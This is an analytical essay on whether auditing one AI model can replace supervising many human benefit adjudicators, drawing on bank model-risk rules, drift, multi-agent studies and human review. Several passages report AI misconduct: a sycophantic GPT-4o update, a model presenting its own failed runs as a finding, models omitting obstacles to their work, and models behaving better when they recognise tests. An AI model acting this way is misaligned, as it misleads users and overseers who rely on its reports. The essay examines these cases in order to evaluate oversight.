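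The bank's reliance on a model is its materiality, which has two parts. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, such as the value of the loans it approves. Purpose is what the bank uses the output for. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or control its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. Three models at an imaginary bank might compare like this:

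| Model | Inherent risk | Exposure | Purpose | Likely checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts how busy branches will be | Low | A few staff rotas | Convenience | List it, and watch for new uses |
| Approves small loans in one state | Medium | $50 million of loans | Credit risk | A moderate validation |
| Approves credit cards nationwide | High | $20 billion of loans | Credit risk | A full validation and frequent monitoring |

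If the bank extended the small-loan model to the whole country, its exposure would rise and the model would need more scrutiny, even if the formula stayed the same. So banks are not supposed to spread the cost of one fixed audit over ever more decisions. The cost per decision can still fall, because the agencies don't ask banks to increase checking in proportion to the number of decisions. This fits the invented agency's simplified calculation, in which a hundred times as many decisions called for ten times as many tests. But the agencies give no formula, and each bank judges for itself which models are material.

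A benefits agency could not copy this ranking unchanged, because SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A bank that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower loses a little profit, but a family wrongly refused unemployment benefit may lose its home. The agency would have to measure exposure by the harm its model could do to claimants.

### One credit model from inventory to redevelopment

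SR 26-2 does not prescribe who does each job. At a large bank, a new model for credit card applications might go through the following stages. (The bank and its figures are illustrative.)

**Inventory.** The head of the card business, who will own the model, enters it in the bank's inventory, along with its purpose, its data sources and the people responsible for it. A separate model risk team puts the model in the top risk tier because it will decide two million applications a year.

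Developers first write down what the model is for and choose the past loans to train it on. They then test it on loans they held back from training and on loans from a later period. The later loans are usually the harder test, because borrowers and the economy may have changed.

Validators from the model risk team first check the model's conceptual soundness, or whether its design makes sense. They might notice that the developers used only loans the bank had approved, so the model has learned nothing about people the bank refused. They may also build a simpler model and study the applications where the two give different results. Validation is also a natural time to run lenders' fairness tests on a credit model.

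The validators next compare the model's predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. For example, they could score borrowers from three years ago using only the information available then, and check who later defaulted.

The agencies call this kind of criticism "effective challenge". The people doing it need enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get things changed. Suppose the validators find that the model underestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people. They need enough influence that the head of the card business can't ignore them, so that they can insist that staff decide those applications until the developers fix the model.

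Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. SR 26-2 allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, but the bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

**Monitoring.** After the launch, analysts in the card business compare predictions with results. Suppose the model estimated a 4% risk of default for each of 10,000 borrowers, so the bank expected 400 defaults but saw 520. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 40.

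A recession affects many borrowers at once, so defaults aren't fully independent. The analysts therefore can't conclude that the formula was badly designed, but its predictions are now too low, whatever the reason. As a temporary fix, the bank can apply an "overlay", a manual adjustment to the model's output. Here it would multiply each predicted risk by 1.3, because 520 is 1.3 times 400.

If the model still ranks borrowers correctly, the developers can recalibrate it so that its percentages match the new default rate. If its AUC has dropped from 0.80 to 0.68, it ranks them much less accurately, and rescaling the percentages won't fix that. The developers then have to build a new version, and the validators have to examine it.

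Internal auditors check that everyone else did their jobs, and generally don't test the model again. For example, they might pick 20 models and check whether the developers fixed the problems that the validators found.

The agencies warn that "even with sound modeling practices and rigorous validation, material model risk can remain." They advise a model's users to learn its limitations, keep monitoring its performance and consider other information. Validators can test a model only on the data and under the conditions available to them. Someone validating a mortgage model in 1995, for example, could not have tested it on a housing market that its use had changed.

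### Bought models and shared data

Banks buy many of their models, and the supplier may refuse to reveal the code, the training data or the method. SR 26-2 still treats validation of these products as important, whether the bank does it or hires someone else to. A bank that can't see inside a model can at least compare the model's predictions with the bank's own results, and keep doing so after the purchase.

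Ongoing monitoring would be useful against a fault like the 2022 error at the credit bureau Equifax. A lender's validation from the year before would not have revealed the fault, because it didn't exist yet. But a lender that tracked applicants' scores every week might have noticed an unexplained fall when Equifax changed its code.

Under SR 26-2, banks should also assess their combined risk from models that use one another's output or share data, assumptions or methods. Suppose a bank has 30 small lending models, each too minor for a full validation, and all of them get applicants' incomes from one supplier. If the supplier starts overstating incomes by 10%, all 30 will approve loans that people can't afford. A bank that assessed each model separately might never have examined the supplier's data closely.

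The inventory helps here if it records each model's data sources. After learning of the supplier's mistake, the bank could list the 30 affected models in minutes instead of asking every department. But a bank's inventory doesn't include how many competitors use the same supplier, so the bank can't use it to measure monoculture across the industry.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012, the year after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The traders had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts.

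The bank limited such risks using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. For example, a portfolio with a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level should lose more than that on only about one trading day in 20.

In January 2012 the office switched to a new VaR model. Its measured risk fell by half overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate's investigation. The new model made the portfolio look much safer, which gave the traders more room under their limit.

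Staff ran the new model by hand on spreadsheets. Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013) reports that, by the bank's account, an overworked employee pasted in the wrong figures. The bank also found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This made the market look half as volatile as it was. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%.

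JPMorgan had staff whose job was to catch such problems. An internal group reviewed the model and described the spreadsheet process as "error prone". A risk committee approved the model, but the bank never automated the calculations. Some of the office's risk managers later said they hadn't felt independent enough to challenge its practices. Another risk model put potential losses at $6.3 billion, which was about right, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage".

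JPMorgan Chase had enough expertise to see the danger, but the people who saw it lacked the independence or influence to stop it. The bank admitted in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that its scrutiny had not kept pace with the activities of its Chief Investment Office. Critics quoted by Fortune suspected that the bank's review of itself avoided damaging conclusions, and much of the blame fell on junior staff and executives who had left. But the OCC also called the way the bank introduced the model "shocking".

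The faulty model did not choose the trades, and a correct one might not have prevented the losses. One failure also can't show how well model risk management usually works. When validators catch a serious fault before launch, the bank has little reason to publicise it, so outsiders hear mostly about the failures.

### What banks spend on checking models

Replacing many decision-makers with a model may leave a bank with one fewer group of people to check, but large banks end up with many models. RMA, a banking industry association, found an average of 175 models per bank in a 2024 survey of 100 senior risk managers, mostly at North American banks. For Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Deloitte (2025) reports averages of 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium-sized banks and 365 at large ones. *Model Risk*, a survey by the trade publication Risk.net, reports that one of the largest US banks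 has between 2,500 and 4,999 models.

KPMG's *Model risk management* (2020) estimates that a large global bank could spend more than $100 million a year on staff and operations for managing model risk. For a bank with 2,500 to 5,000 models, $100 million is $20,000 to $40,000 per model. If an employee costs $200,000 a year, a figure chosen for illustration, that would pay for five to ten weeks of one person's time per model, covering everything from keeping the inventory to validation and monitoring. This is only a rough guide because the spending estimate and the model count come from different surveys and years. A bank should spend much more than the average on a model that approves millions of loans and much less on a minor one.

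An earlier RMA survey of 53 institutions found that the median bank employed two model developers for every validator. If the invented agency had four developers and followed this ratio, it would need two validators, at an illustrative cost of $400,000. That is slightly more than its $360,000 audit, and the agency would pay it every year. It would still be only 40 cents per decision, but the agency would probably need other models too, perhaps to read payslips or flag suspected fraud, and each would need checking.

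Banks have trouble directing this effort where it matters most. In RMA's 2024 survey, banks rated about a third of their models high risk, a third moderate and a third low, and cost was the main obstacle to expanding validation. Yet banks told Risk.net that they review lower-risk models too much (*Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*).

Many banks have no written plan for what to do if one of their most important models fails. Risk.net also found that banks tend to validate models well before launch but improvise when problems arise later. This is a serious weakness because even a bank that detects a fault quickly keeps doing harm until it agrees on what to do.

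### What the new guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. SR 11-7 was also guidance, but GAO concluded that it was a rule, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks.

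The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It generally does not cover smaller banks unless they rely heavily on complex models. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state agencies' umbrella group has published questions about AI that examiners may ask.

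The definition of a model is also narrow. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules that don't rely on such theories. Michigan's MiDAS system, which used chains of if-then rules to find people guilty of fraud, would probably not have counted, even though it could repeat a mistake thousands of times, as a statistical model could.

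When the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on safety and legal compliance (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The general principles of SR 26-2 still apply to credit scores.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence), which is its most important gap for an agency planning to use a language model. To explain the exclusion, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new and fast-changing technology may need a different approach.

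Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still address the risks of generative AI, even without specific guidance. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

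In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have done so.

The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and suggests basing the strength of controls more on the harm a failure would do than on the system's technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-following agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

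The OCC's framework for banks' use of superintelligence does not create enforceable standards. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework suggests that banks monitor rare but seriously harmful events as well as average performance. It also suggests that banks decide how often to validate a system, and how independent the validators should be, based on how quickly the system changes and whether it gives consistent answers.

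Britain's expectations are stricter. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set them out in a 2023 statement, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It covers banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These banks should make a named senior manager responsible for model risk management as a whole, whereas SR 26-2 calls only for clear roles and accountability.

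SS1/23 has no exception for generative AI. It also asks banks to consider applying the same controls to complex rule-based systems that have a material effect on decisions, even if they aren't strictly models. A British bank that built something like MiDAS would therefore have to consider whether to validate it. Most banks in the Risk.net survey expect regulators' scrutiny of their models to ease in the United States and tighten in Europe.

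## Does an audit still describe the system once it is in use?

Banks keep monitoring their models after validating them because a result from March may no longer hold in September. A benefits agency would have the same problem. Its auditors would test one version of the system, with particular instructions and tools, on a particular set of claims. Auditing one model is cheaper than checking 1,000 adjudicators only if that system, or one that behaves like it, then makes the decisions.

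### When the system changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. Staff ran the model on standard sets of questions and on safety tests, which dealt mostly with malicious users, and experts talked to it. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The model did well on the question sets, and the trial users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

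The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial also relied on users' approval, and because people often like being agreed with, flattery can look like an improvement in such a test.

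OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It finished releasing the new version on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. Michigan took 22 months to stop its automatic fraud findings. But ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, and OpenAI was watching their feedback, whereas a claimant sees only one decision and has little to compare it with.

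A system can also change while its model stays the same, if its instructions change. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An auditor who tested the model with those instructions would therefore get a better result than one who tested it without them, and neither result would apply to an agency that wrote its own instructions.

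The software around the model can matter even more. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 62.7% of the abstract puzzles in a benchmark in one test set-up and 99.9% in another.

### When the cases change

A model can become less accurate even if nobody touches it, because the cases it receives change. This is called drift.

Many American hospitals use a model from the health-records company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For a 2021 paper in JAMA Network Open, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 hospitals before and after the first Covid-19 patients arrived. They found that daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts were probably justified, since hospitals had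 postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But nurses and doctors had to respond to far more alerts per patient than planned.

The invented agency could see its error rate rise in the same way. Suppose, as before, that its model is wrong on 2% of ordinary claims and 40% of seasonal workers' claims, and that seasonal workers make up 8% of claimants. The overall error rate is 5%. If a bad summer for tourism doubles their share to 16%, the error rate rises to about 8%, which over a year would mean 30,000 more wrong decisions. (These figures are illustrative.)

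This kind of drift is fairly easy to detect if the agency records which claimants are seasonal workers, because a computer can track their share every week without anyone reviewing a decision. Drift is harder to detect when the claims look the same but the right answers change. If a court rules that people who quit to care for a sick parent now qualify, the model may keep rejecting their claims, and the statistics on incoming claims will look normal. The agency would need someone to review recent decisions under the new rule.

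Human adjudicators can miss a new ruling too. But 1,000 people are unlikely to all miss it, and one who has heard about it can tell the others.

### When the test differs from the work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees.

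*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score is the share of the requirements for an employee's work that the model's work meets. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch would reject or send back work that scored 65%. In one task, the earlier GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

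Only a month earlier, Hong and colleagues had found the two companies' previous models tied at 65%. If the tasks were comparable, one round of updates created a gap between the companies' models that was barely visible in the index.

An index averages different strengths, so the model with the higher score can still be weaker at a particular task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering.

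Tests based on real work don't always agree either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design. They left out government work to focus on fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. An agency choosing between these two models would learn very little from these rankings about how well either would decide unemployment claims.

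Even the agency's own past claims can make a misleading test. A closed file often contains documents that arrived after the first decision, such as a payslip the claimant sent with an appeal. If auditors give the model the complete file, they make the task easier than it will be in use. They should remove anything the agency didn't have when it first decided the claim.

Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, auditors will underestimate how often it goes wrong in use.

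### When copies of a model work together

If 1,000 copies of a model decide separate claims, they don't affect one another, and an audit of one copy covers them all. That audit may not be enough if the copies divide up a task or compete for something they all need.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

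The agents could not meet both goals, so the experiment showed which one they would sacrifice. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them and discharging everyone else would already cost $1,445 per patient.

In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the program into eight parts for the others to write. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

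The models ranked very differently on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An auditor could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to the others to act. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, and less likely to fix it if they saw that it was missing patients. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in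 the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The study covers only Claude models and deliberately used conflicting goals, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. But an agency could easily create a similar arrangement. If one agent checks wages, another weighs the employer's account and a third writes the decision, each may do its part well while none checks whether the result makes sense.

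Agents may also work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. They compared one agent acting for everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could send each other messages:

| Task | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
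|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible result | 64% | 30% |
| Getting code approved before a deadline | Share of the best possible result | 92% | 81% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The teams failed for different reasons. When teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In another task, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent went ahead before the message reached it.

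Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents three more instructions, including one to finish the booking before ending the call, and the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95%. This was higher than the single agent's rate without those instructions.

The invented agency could face this situation if claimants and employers start using their own agents to deal with it. Its auditors could test how its model responds to some of those agents, but the agency wouldn't control which agents people used or when those agents changed. Such tests also take a lot of computation. Running 74 of the scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

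Copies of a model can cause trouble without communicating if they all react in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, and the group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose the first and at least two chose the second. Before choosing, the agents all received the same number in some trials and different numbers in others. In two of the models, the agents chose each service about equally often in both cases, but the groups' results differed markedly, which an auditor who only counted individual choices would have missed.

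A traffic experiment, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), also found that agents with the same model reacted alike to a shared warning, which slowed their journeys. In one mixed group, people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80. The paper recommends testing populations of agents as well as individuals. At the invented agency, for example, every copy might send its doubtful claims to whichever office had the shortest queue that morning and overwhelm it by noon.

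### What an agency can do with software but not with people

Supporters of auditing can reply that software changes are much easier to control than changes in a workforce. An agency can go back to an old version of a system, but it can't restore last year's staff. It can also record which version, instructions and documents produced each decision. If version 14 turns out to be faulty, the agency can list every claim that version decided.

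Developers can test a new version on the same tasks as the old one. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and the new model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also checked that methods people had previously used to get around its safeguards no longer worked. Repeating old tests after a change is called regression testing. An agency can use it to check every later version for each fault it has already found.

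Developers can also release a new version in stages. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. If the invented agency gave a new version 5% of its claims for two weeks, that version would handle about 1,900 claims. If it were wrong on 8% of them instead of 5%, it would make about 58 extra mistakes. Switching every claim at once would lead to about 1,150 extra mistakes over the same two weeks.

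The agency could run the old version on the same 1,900 claims for about $850, at the earlier illustrative price of 44 cents a claim. Reviewers could then concentrate on the claims where the two versions disagree, because the update could have changed the outcome only for those claims.

A staged release has these advantages, but it helps only if someone measures what has gone wrong. OpenAI tried the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small group of users before releasing it widely, and the trial made the company more confident in it. The stages also have to last long enough. Two weeks is enough time to compare decisions but far too short to learn how judges will rule on appeals.

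An agency that rents its model also needs the supplier's cooperation. If the supplier can replace the model without notice or withdraw the old version, the agency may be unable to go back to it.

### How versions multiply the cost of an audit

The invented agency's first audit cost about $360,000, including $200,000 for setup. That price was for one version of one system. Suppose the agency takes claims online, by phone and on paper, each in English and Spanish, and uses different instructions and software for each of these six configurations. If the supplier also releases five versions of the model in a year, about as many major updates as GPT-4o had in its first year, the agency will use 30 combinations of model version and configuration.

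The cost depends on how the agency tests them:

| Approach | Human reviews | Illustrative cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Audit one combination only | 3,162 | $360,000 |
| Repeat the full audit for all 30 | 94,860 | $5.0 million |
| Audit all 30, but match each audit to its number of claims | about 17,300 | $1.1 million |
| Audit the six configurations once, then re-test automatically | about 9,750 | $700,000 |

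Repeating the full audit 30 times would cost more than the $3.65 million needed to measure every adjudicator. It would also be wasteful, because each combination decides only about 33,000 claims and so, by the earlier square-root rule, needs 577 reviews instead of 3,162. Together, the 30 smaller audits need about 5.5 times as many reviews as one full audit (the square root of 30).

In the last row, reviewers establish the right answers for about 7,750 claims spread over the six configurations. Each new version of the model then decides the same claims, and a computer compares its decisions with the stored answers. The total includes 500 new human reviews after each of the four later updates, in case the new version has faults that the stored claims don't reveal. The total excludes any extra work to set up tests for six configurations instead of one.

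Automatic re-testing saves even more money when changes are frequent. If the agency edited its instructions every week, running all the stored claims after each edit would cost about $177,000 a year in computing. Auditing each week's system as a new one, with fresh human reviews, would cost about $2.8 million a year, even if each audit were sized to the number of claims that week's system handled.

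The stored answers need maintenance too. If the state raises the earnings threshold, some claims that used to qualify no longer will, and a model that applies the new law correctly will appear to get them wrong until someone updates the answers. If officials tune the instructions until the model passes every stored claim, it will do better on those claims than on new ones. The agency can prevent this by keeping some stored claims secret from the people who write the instructions and replacing them regularly.

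## What supervision is still needed after an audit?

Suppose the invented agency's auditors estimate an error rate of 5%, which the agency had decided in advance to accept, and nobody has changed the system since the audit. About 50,000 claimants a year will still get the wrong decision, and the auditors could identify about 160 of them from their sample of 3,162 files.

Individual mistakes still have to be corrected even when the average error rate is tolerable. If a woman qualifies for unemployment benefit, the law entitles her to the money whether the agency is wrong about one claimant in 20 or one in 2,000. She needs a way to get a wrong refusal overturned, and someone must be accountable if the agency keeps making the same mistake.

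### How many people would appeal?

Suppose the model refuses half of the million claims, and 30,000 of those refusals are wrong. (The other 20,000 mistakes are payments to people who didn't qualify, and they have no reason to complain.) Suppose also that an appeal takes three times as long as an ordinary decision and costs $150, and that the person who hears it always gets the right answer. The workload then depends on how many people appeal. All of these figures are illustrative:

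| Wrongly refused who appeal | Rightly refused who appeal | Appeals | Staff needed | Cost | Wrong refusals left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 10,900 | 33 | $1.6 million | 28,500 |
| 10% | 4% | 21,800 | 65 | $3.3 million | 27,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 59,000 | 177 | $8.9 million | 18,000 |

Even in the middle row, appeals cost nine times as much as the $360,000 audit. The agency would also have to supervise the 65 people who hear the appeals.

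An agency can have few successful appeals and still make many mistakes. In the middle row, appeals overturn 3,000 decisions, or 0.3% of the total, when the true error rate is 5%. The number of successful appeals can also stay the same while mistakes increase. If a fault doubled the wrong refusals to 60,000, and a confusing new letter halved the share of people who appealed, the agency would still see 3,000 successful appeals, though a careful official might notice that appellants were now winning 25% of the time instead of 14%.

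Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many of them don't know about the right or lack the means to use it. Some never see the decision, as happened to many of the people MiDAS accused of fraud in Michigan.

The agency can look for mistakes without waiting for appeals. In the middle row, reviewing a random sample of 1,000 unappealed refusals would find about 56 wrong ones. The agency could also use an AI grader to pick out suspect decisions. In the earlier example, this method found mistakes for about $71 each, whereas appeals cost about $1,090 for each mistake they correct. But reviewers see only what is already in the file. A claimant who appeals can add to it, for example with a text message in which her manager says there is no more work.

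### Can people catch a model's mistakes?

Many governments want a person to check an algorithm's decision before it takes effect. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on this kind of oversight. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, some let officials override the computer, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies depend on.

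An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Officials who do use their own judgment often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, and American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. Explaining the algorithm may not help, since in some studies explanations made people trust its advice more even when it was wrong. Green adds that policies requiring human oversight make flawed systems look safe and shift blame from the leaders who chose those systems to front-line staff with little power.

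Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions, so they reduce errors only if they fix more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose people review all of the model's decisions and fix a third of its 50,000 mistakes, or about 16,700. If they also overturn 2% of the 950,000 correct decisions, they create 19,000 new mistakes, and the agency ends up with about 2,300 more mistakes than it would have had without review.

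It may be realistic to expect human reviewers to catch a third of an AI's errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38.

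Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers would filter out discrimination. They asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make decisions with advice from an AI system. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that ran the project, reports that participants were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system was programmed to be fair. Fair advice reduced gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected the results.

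People who know the work may be less likely to follow wrong AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, and four without it. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy.

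*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the most encouraging result, from a randomised trial in a working child-protection agency. Staff were given an algorithm's predictions while they chose which cases to investigate, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The staff did not follow the predictions mechanically, and Grimon and Mills estimate that staff and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. This is a counterexample to Green's pessimism, but the staff were using predictions to make their own decisions, which is a different job from checking decisions a model has already made.

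Green's evidence is therefore enough to show that a legal requirement for human review guarantees very little. It doesn't show that review must fail.

### Conditions for useful review

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If an agency's staff can approve a refusal with one click but must write a page to overturn it, they will probably approve too many refusals.

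Software can reduce the effort of human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking whether a lender's court filing meets the legal requirements when the person being sued hasn't responded. The tool cited the relevant evidence. Reviewers who used it were about five percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time. They made 62% fewer errors on the requirement about the balance of the debt.

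*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets out further conditions. Reviewers should be able to do the task unaided, have enough time and evidence, and record their own judgment before they see the model's. Managers should slip known mistakes into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. If the invented agency planted 200 wrong decisions and its reviewers caught 60, their catch rate would be about 30%, give or take six points. Managers can also compare how often a reviewer overrules the model with how often the model is wrong. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that 100 decisions in a row are all correct is less than 1%, so a reviewer who approved all 100 almost certainly missed an error.

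A reviewer who judges first has to decide the whole claim again. If people did this for every claim, the agency would need its 1,000 adjudicators back. It therefore has to choose which claims people review, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on this choice. In the earlier example, an AI grader flagged 60,000 decisions as suspect, of which 42,000 were wrong. Reviewers who caught a third of those mistakes and wrongly changed 2% of the 18,000 correct decisions would fix 14,000 errors and create 360, but the same reviewers would do more harm than good if they reviewed every decision.

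A good audit result could make reviewers careless. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked less and let errors through when the experimenter gave them a falsely low error rate. The experiment didn't test people, but a manager who announces that the model is 95% accurate should expect some staff to check its decisions less carefully.

### From front-line staff to designers

When an agency automates its decisions, the freedom to interpret the rules moves from claims handlers to system designers. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change at the Dutch student grants office.

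Staff at the student aid office once had great freedom in deciding how much aid to give. They gave one girl less than a boy would have received because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for college. By the early 1980s, officers mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

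Automation removed much of this arbitrary power, but somebody still had to decide what vague legal terms meant before a computer could apply them. The system's designers turned the rules on student travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Automation can also remove useful flexibility. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing. The automated system that began in 1990 charged a fixed amount, and the law no longer allowed the reduction.

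Bovens and Zouridis studied two agencies with detailed rules, and they limit their argument to organisations that process thousands of routine cases, as the invented agency does. Suppose six people write the instructions for the agency's model, and one of them adds that a claimant who "stopped turning up" has quit. An adjudicator with the same idea could misjudge at most 1,000 claims a year, but the instruction would affect every such claim in the state, including those of people who were in hospital.

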